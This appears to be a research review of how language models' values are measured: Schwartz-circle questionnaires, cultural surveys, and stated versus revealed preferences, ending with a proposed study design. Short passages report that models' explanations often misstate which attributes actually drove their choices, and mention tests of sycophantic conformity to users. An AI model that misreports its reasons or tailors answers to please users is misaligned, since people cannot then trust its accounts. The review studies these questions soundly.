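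To test the theory, researchers have people read short portraits, such as one of somebody who thinks it important to look after those close to them. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The researchers average the ratings for each value, correlate every pair of values across respondents, and scale the correlations into a two-dimensional map. Since the theory fixes the order of the values in advance, the map could contradict it. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, used data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups as their human benchmark. The values in that map form a rough circle in the expected order. (The questionnaire has 57 portraits and covers a later version of the theory, which divides the ten values into 19.)

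### Whether language models reproduce the circle

Correlations require respondents who differ, so one language model answering one prompt can't produce a circle. Rozen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four told the model to answer as a person with a certain name, demographic profile, persona or value. The prompt that assigns a value, such as obeying all rules and laws, is called a value anchor.

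After a Procrustes fit to the human map of values, the remaining misfit was 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt and 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchors. The poor fit with the basic prompt is weak evidence that models relate values differently from humans, because there was little to correlate. According to Rozen and colleagues, the runs either hardly differed or gave inconsistent answers to portraits of the same value.

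The success of the anchors has a simple explanation. When the prompt raised one value, the models also gave high ratings to its neighbours and low ratings to the values opposite, and the ratings fell away around the circle in roughly a cosine curve. Suppose the curve is exact and the researcher anchors on values spaced evenly around the circle. If $\theta_i$ is the angle at which value $i$ lies, the correlation between values $i$ and $j$ across all the runs is then

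$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

If ten values were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. The correlations between human values are much weaker. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values shown in people's conversations and found Schwartz's order, but neighbours correlated at 0.26 and opposites at −0.17. Both patterns would give a circular map, and a Procrustes fit that resizes the maps would hide the difference in strength.

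A follow-up study, *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), gave seven models prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." The similarity between the models' maps and the human one ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit. Average similarity was highest when 53 percent of the simulated population received no value prompt, a share chosen to match an estimate of how many people have no single dominant value. Both studies are good evidence that language models have learned how human priorities relate to each other. But the prompts told the models to answer as particular kinds of people, so the circle describes how the models portray people, not the models' own values.

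Much of the circle is also present in the wording of the questionnaire. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, embedded the 57 portraits without asking a model to answer them. Similarities between the embeddings explained 55 percent of the variance in the similarities between values in human data. The raw embeddings produced no negative similarities, so they subtracted the average of all the portraits from each one. That step guarantees some negative similarities whatever the questionnaire is about, so the evidence is in which values end up opposed. A study that finds the circle in a model's answers should check how much of it remains after controlling for this baseline.

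Models' mistakes also show how they relate values. Chetvergov and colleagues had 20 models identify the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models were right 68 percent of the time, and 51 percent of their errors fell on a neighbouring value on the circle, compared with 24 percent expected from their general preferences for certain labels. Some errors were mostly in one direction, which distances on a circle can't represent. For example, models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5 percent of cases but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9 percent.

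Schwartz's circle has turned up in hidden states too. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared directions for values that a model expresses unprompted with directions for values that it is prompted to express. Only the part common to both formed the circle. This suggests that the circle is part of general knowledge about values, which the model uses in both cases, and that whatever is distinctive about its unprompted expression is organized differently.

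Schwartz's values are an etic scheme when applied to language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) instead built a set of values for models themselves: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking correlated at −0.78 with Schwartz's security, but rationality had no strong counterpart among Schwartz's values, so a researcher who used only Schwartz's questionnaire would have missed it.

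Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, concluding that models have a concentrated value system of their own. They put World Values Survey questions to 106 models in 625 scenarios and scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country.

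The answers seem to cluster, but the comparison with countries exaggerates how strange they are. National averages lie close together because averaging cancels out individual differences, so one person with firm opinions could also be further from every country than the countries are from each other. Repeated answers from one model should also vary less than answers from thousands of people. A fairer comparison would give individual people the same questions in the same 625 scenarios.

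### What matters in a culture

People can also say what matters to them without a fixed list of values. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses an open question, much like a free list, about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" people in nine countries considered most important in their culture. A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, religious rituals and architecture, and the share of each category formed each country's profile.

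The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country's culture, using 85 prompts sampled five times each, and recorded which categories each response mentioned. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less closely the more a country differed culturally from the United States, while Gemini's match was fairly steady. The researchers calculated each model's error for a category by subtracting the human share from the model's share, and these errors correlated at about 0.97 across the three models. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias common to the way such models are trained.

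That correlation is much weaker evidence of shared bias than it appears, because each model's errors are calculated by subtracting the same human profile. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45 percent of people's answers on average, and most other categories made up less than 8 percent each. If two models spread their mentions almost evenly across categories, with unrelated deviations of about 2 percentage points, their errors would still correlate at about 0.97, because both would mention architecture far less than people did. Correlating the models' profiles directly, without subtracting the human profile, would be a better test.

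The response format also limits how well a model can match people. If every response mentions architecture along with five other categories, architecture's share is 17 percent. For that share to reach 45 percent, each response could mention only about two categories. People wrote short answers and models wrote long ones, so some of what MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues describe as an encyclopedic view of culture may be due to answer length. They acknowledge that the people and the models also received different kinds of question. The human profile may also contain some prompt echo, because the question mentions artifacts and practices, and the two largest categories were physical spaces and social practices.

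None of this shows that the models represent these cultures well. Asking the models the survey question itself, with a length limit, would show how much of the mismatch remains.

### Survey answers under small changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all at temperature zero.

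Stability means that trivial changes in presentation shouldn't alter the result. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with an option's full text instead of its label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change in format alone could therefore make a model's answers resemble those of a different country. In a second experiment, models rated cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to give reasons for their ratings, several of their apparent preferences changed, most of all the one between long-term and short-term orientation.

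Extrapolation means that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. Groupings of countries based on one or two cultural dimensions matched the fuller groupings little better than chance. The same was true of human data, so the result is a reason for caution about judging any respondent, human or model, from a few dimensions.

Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given country do. When instructed to answer for 15 countries, models gave sets of answers that were on average six times as far apart as the countries' real answers. With prompts optimized on half the questions, they were still about twice as far apart. Part of the gap may come from comparing single sets of model answers with summaries of whole populations, which individual variation hardly affects.

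Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The original study made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues offered a scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison of 11 countries, and when they removed the midpoint, unequal preferences returned. The ranking therefore depends on the response format. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat the countries equally in practice, because "no preference" is the socially approved reply and a small leaning could still affect decisions that allow no neutral option.

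*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey items in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the instruction was more effective at bringing them closer to those of people in the relevant country. Combining the instruction with that country's language worked no better than giving the instruction in English. Across prompts, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, so they may match these countries partly because the countries' average answers are near the middle of the scale.

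The two studies are compatible because a model's answers can vary with the format and still fall in the same region on average. If so, a single survey is weak evidence of how a model tends to answer, but an average over many formats and languages describes a real tendency.

### Stated values and choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models and 47 people filled in a Schwartz questionnaire, then responded to dilemmas taken from Reddit by choosing among four actions, each expressing a different value. Across the ten values, questionnaire scores correlated with choices at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, so these results don't show that models are less consistent than people, or even that either group is very inconsistent.

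The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between models, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. However, the average of the people's choices correlated with the models' choices at 0.99. The options, which two language models wrote, could account for much of this agreement. If the action expressing power is usually poor advice for a family quarrel, most sensible respondents will avoid it whatever they think of power. Having people rate how good each option is as advice, regardless of values, would help separate the effect of respondents' values from the effect of advice quality.

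How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on whether it can abstain. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values with rankings inferred from their choices in dilemmas. The rankings agreed better when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the values in the abstract and the researchers dropped those answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few definite choices remained. Forcing a choice can thus produce a ranking where a model is indifferent, but letting models abstain in both tasks may leave too few choices to rank their values reliably.

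Researchers can also infer priorities from choices without asking about values at all. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They fitted a weight $\beta_f$ to each attribute $f$, so that the probability $p$ of choosing option A satisfies

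$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is A's level minus B's on that attribute, and $\beta_0$ measures any general preference for option A. The same method would work for virtues. Suppose a model choosing between two job candidates has weights of 1.5 for honesty and 0.5 for loyalty, with no general preference for A. Candidate A is one level higher on honesty and two levels lower on loyalty. The sum is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the model picks A 62 percent of the time because A's advantage in honesty outweighs its disadvantage in loyalty.

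The fitted weights predicted 80 percent of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the most important one under the fitted weights only 61 percent of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models almost never named it. Their explanations were an unreliable guide to the weights, though not arbitrary. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the fitted weights, since a simple sum can't represent a rule such as "ignore price if safety is low".

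The gap is wider when the task doesn't resemble the questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires, then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and conformity to a user's opinion. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

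Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. In people, traits predict behaviour because individuals differ. Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, where answers varied only with the system prompt, temperature and random draw, so the traits themselves may have varied too little to predict behaviour. Their persona test is stronger evidence because it deliberately produced a large change in self-reports. Telling models to be agreeable raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

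Yehudai and colleagues found that value prompts carried over to other answers. Their models largely reproduced the links seen in people between values and things like charitable giving, helpfulness and everyday habits. But most of those measures were also questionnaires, which the models answered under the same persona. A persona may carry over easily from one questionnaire about a person to another, but much less easily to a task that never mentions what the person is like.

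### Values coded from conversations

Studying real conversations avoids the artificial choices but gives researchers less control. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, all of which called for some subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values shown in the assistant's replies. The resulting taxonomy groups 3,307 values under five headings: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

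Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23 percent of conversations, and transparency in 17 percent. Other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Practical and epistemic values made up over half of all mentions, although few standard schemes of human values include anything like logical coherence. A researcher who started from the eight virtues would have missed most of these values.

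However, how often a value appears doesn't show how much priority Claude gives it. Clarity may be common because users often want clear text and no other value conflicts with it. Under the coding instructions, a value also counted as the assistant's if the assistant helped the user pursue it, so a request for an efficient spreadsheet could count as evidence that Claude values efficiency. Conflicts between Claude's values and the user's are better evidence of priority. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3 percent of conversations, often when users sought harmful content, and when it did, it tended to state ethical principles openly.

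Human reviewers judged the coded values accurate 98.8 percent of the time. They checked whether the listed values fit the conversation, which doesn't show whether another coder would have listed the same ones. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, acknowledge that Claude may be biased toward finding helpfulness in its own replies. Having people and another company's model code a sample would show how large any such bias is.

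*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that the values measured by questionnaires often differ from those found in open-ended conversations. Both measurements can be accurate, because users choose what the conversations are about, while researchers choose the questionnaire items.

### A proposed study

The design proposed below would apply four tasks to the same model and the same virtues, so that differences between the results could not come from using different models or virtues.

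The researcher would begin by asking the model for free lists of the virtues that matter to it and of the virtues most people admire. People would code the lists and pick the items for the later tasks, including a few that the model seldom names. If these were the eight virtues, the model would then sort them and judge every triad, both with and without an instruction to answer as most people would. A group of people would do the same tasks.

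For the choices, the model would act as an assistant in realistic cases that set two virtues against each other without naming either. In one, a manager tells it to leave a known fault out of an email to a customer. People who haven't seen the model's answers would judge which virtue each possible action expresses, and how reasonable the action is apart from that. With 30 settings, such as a clinic, a school and a bank, and ten cases for each of the 28 pairs of virtues, the model would make 8,400 decisions. If $w_i$ is the weight of virtue $i$ in a setting, the researcher would fit the weights so that the model acts on $i$ over $j$ with probability

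$$P = \frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_i}+e^{w_j}}$$

A virtue's average weight would show its priority, which the researcher could compare with its salience in the free lists. Correlating the weights across settings would show which virtues rise and fall together, and the researcher could compare this pattern with the sorts and triads. This adapts Schwartz's method, using settings in place of people. Only differences between weights affect the choices, so the researcher would make the weights in each setting sum to zero. With eight equally variable virtues, this makes the average correlation about −0.14, so a slight negative correlation wouldn't be evidence of conflict.

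| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Weights from half the cases in a setting don't predict choices in the other half | The model has no stable priorities in these cases, and the other comparisons with choices can't be interpreted |
| Sorts and triads agree with each other but not with the choices | The model relates the words consistently, but there is no sign that this structure guides its decisions |
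| Free lists match the average weights, but sorts and triads don't match the correlations | The model's stated priorities are informative about its choices, while its map of the virtues is not |
| The model's list for itself differs from its weights, and its list for most people is no closer | Neither list is a good guide to its decisions |
| The two instructions give the same lists, sorts and triads | The study can't separate the model's own answers from its predictions about people |
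| All four tasks agree, and an embedding of the words predicts the choices less well | The model has a value structure that extends from words to decisions, at least in settings like these |

Agreement in the last row could still come from the researcher's choice of cases. To check this, the researcher could fit the comparison on 20 of the settings and predict the model's choices in the other ten, using cases written by someone who hasn't seen the map. If the map links caution with obedience, the model should also become more obedient in settings where it becomes more cautious.
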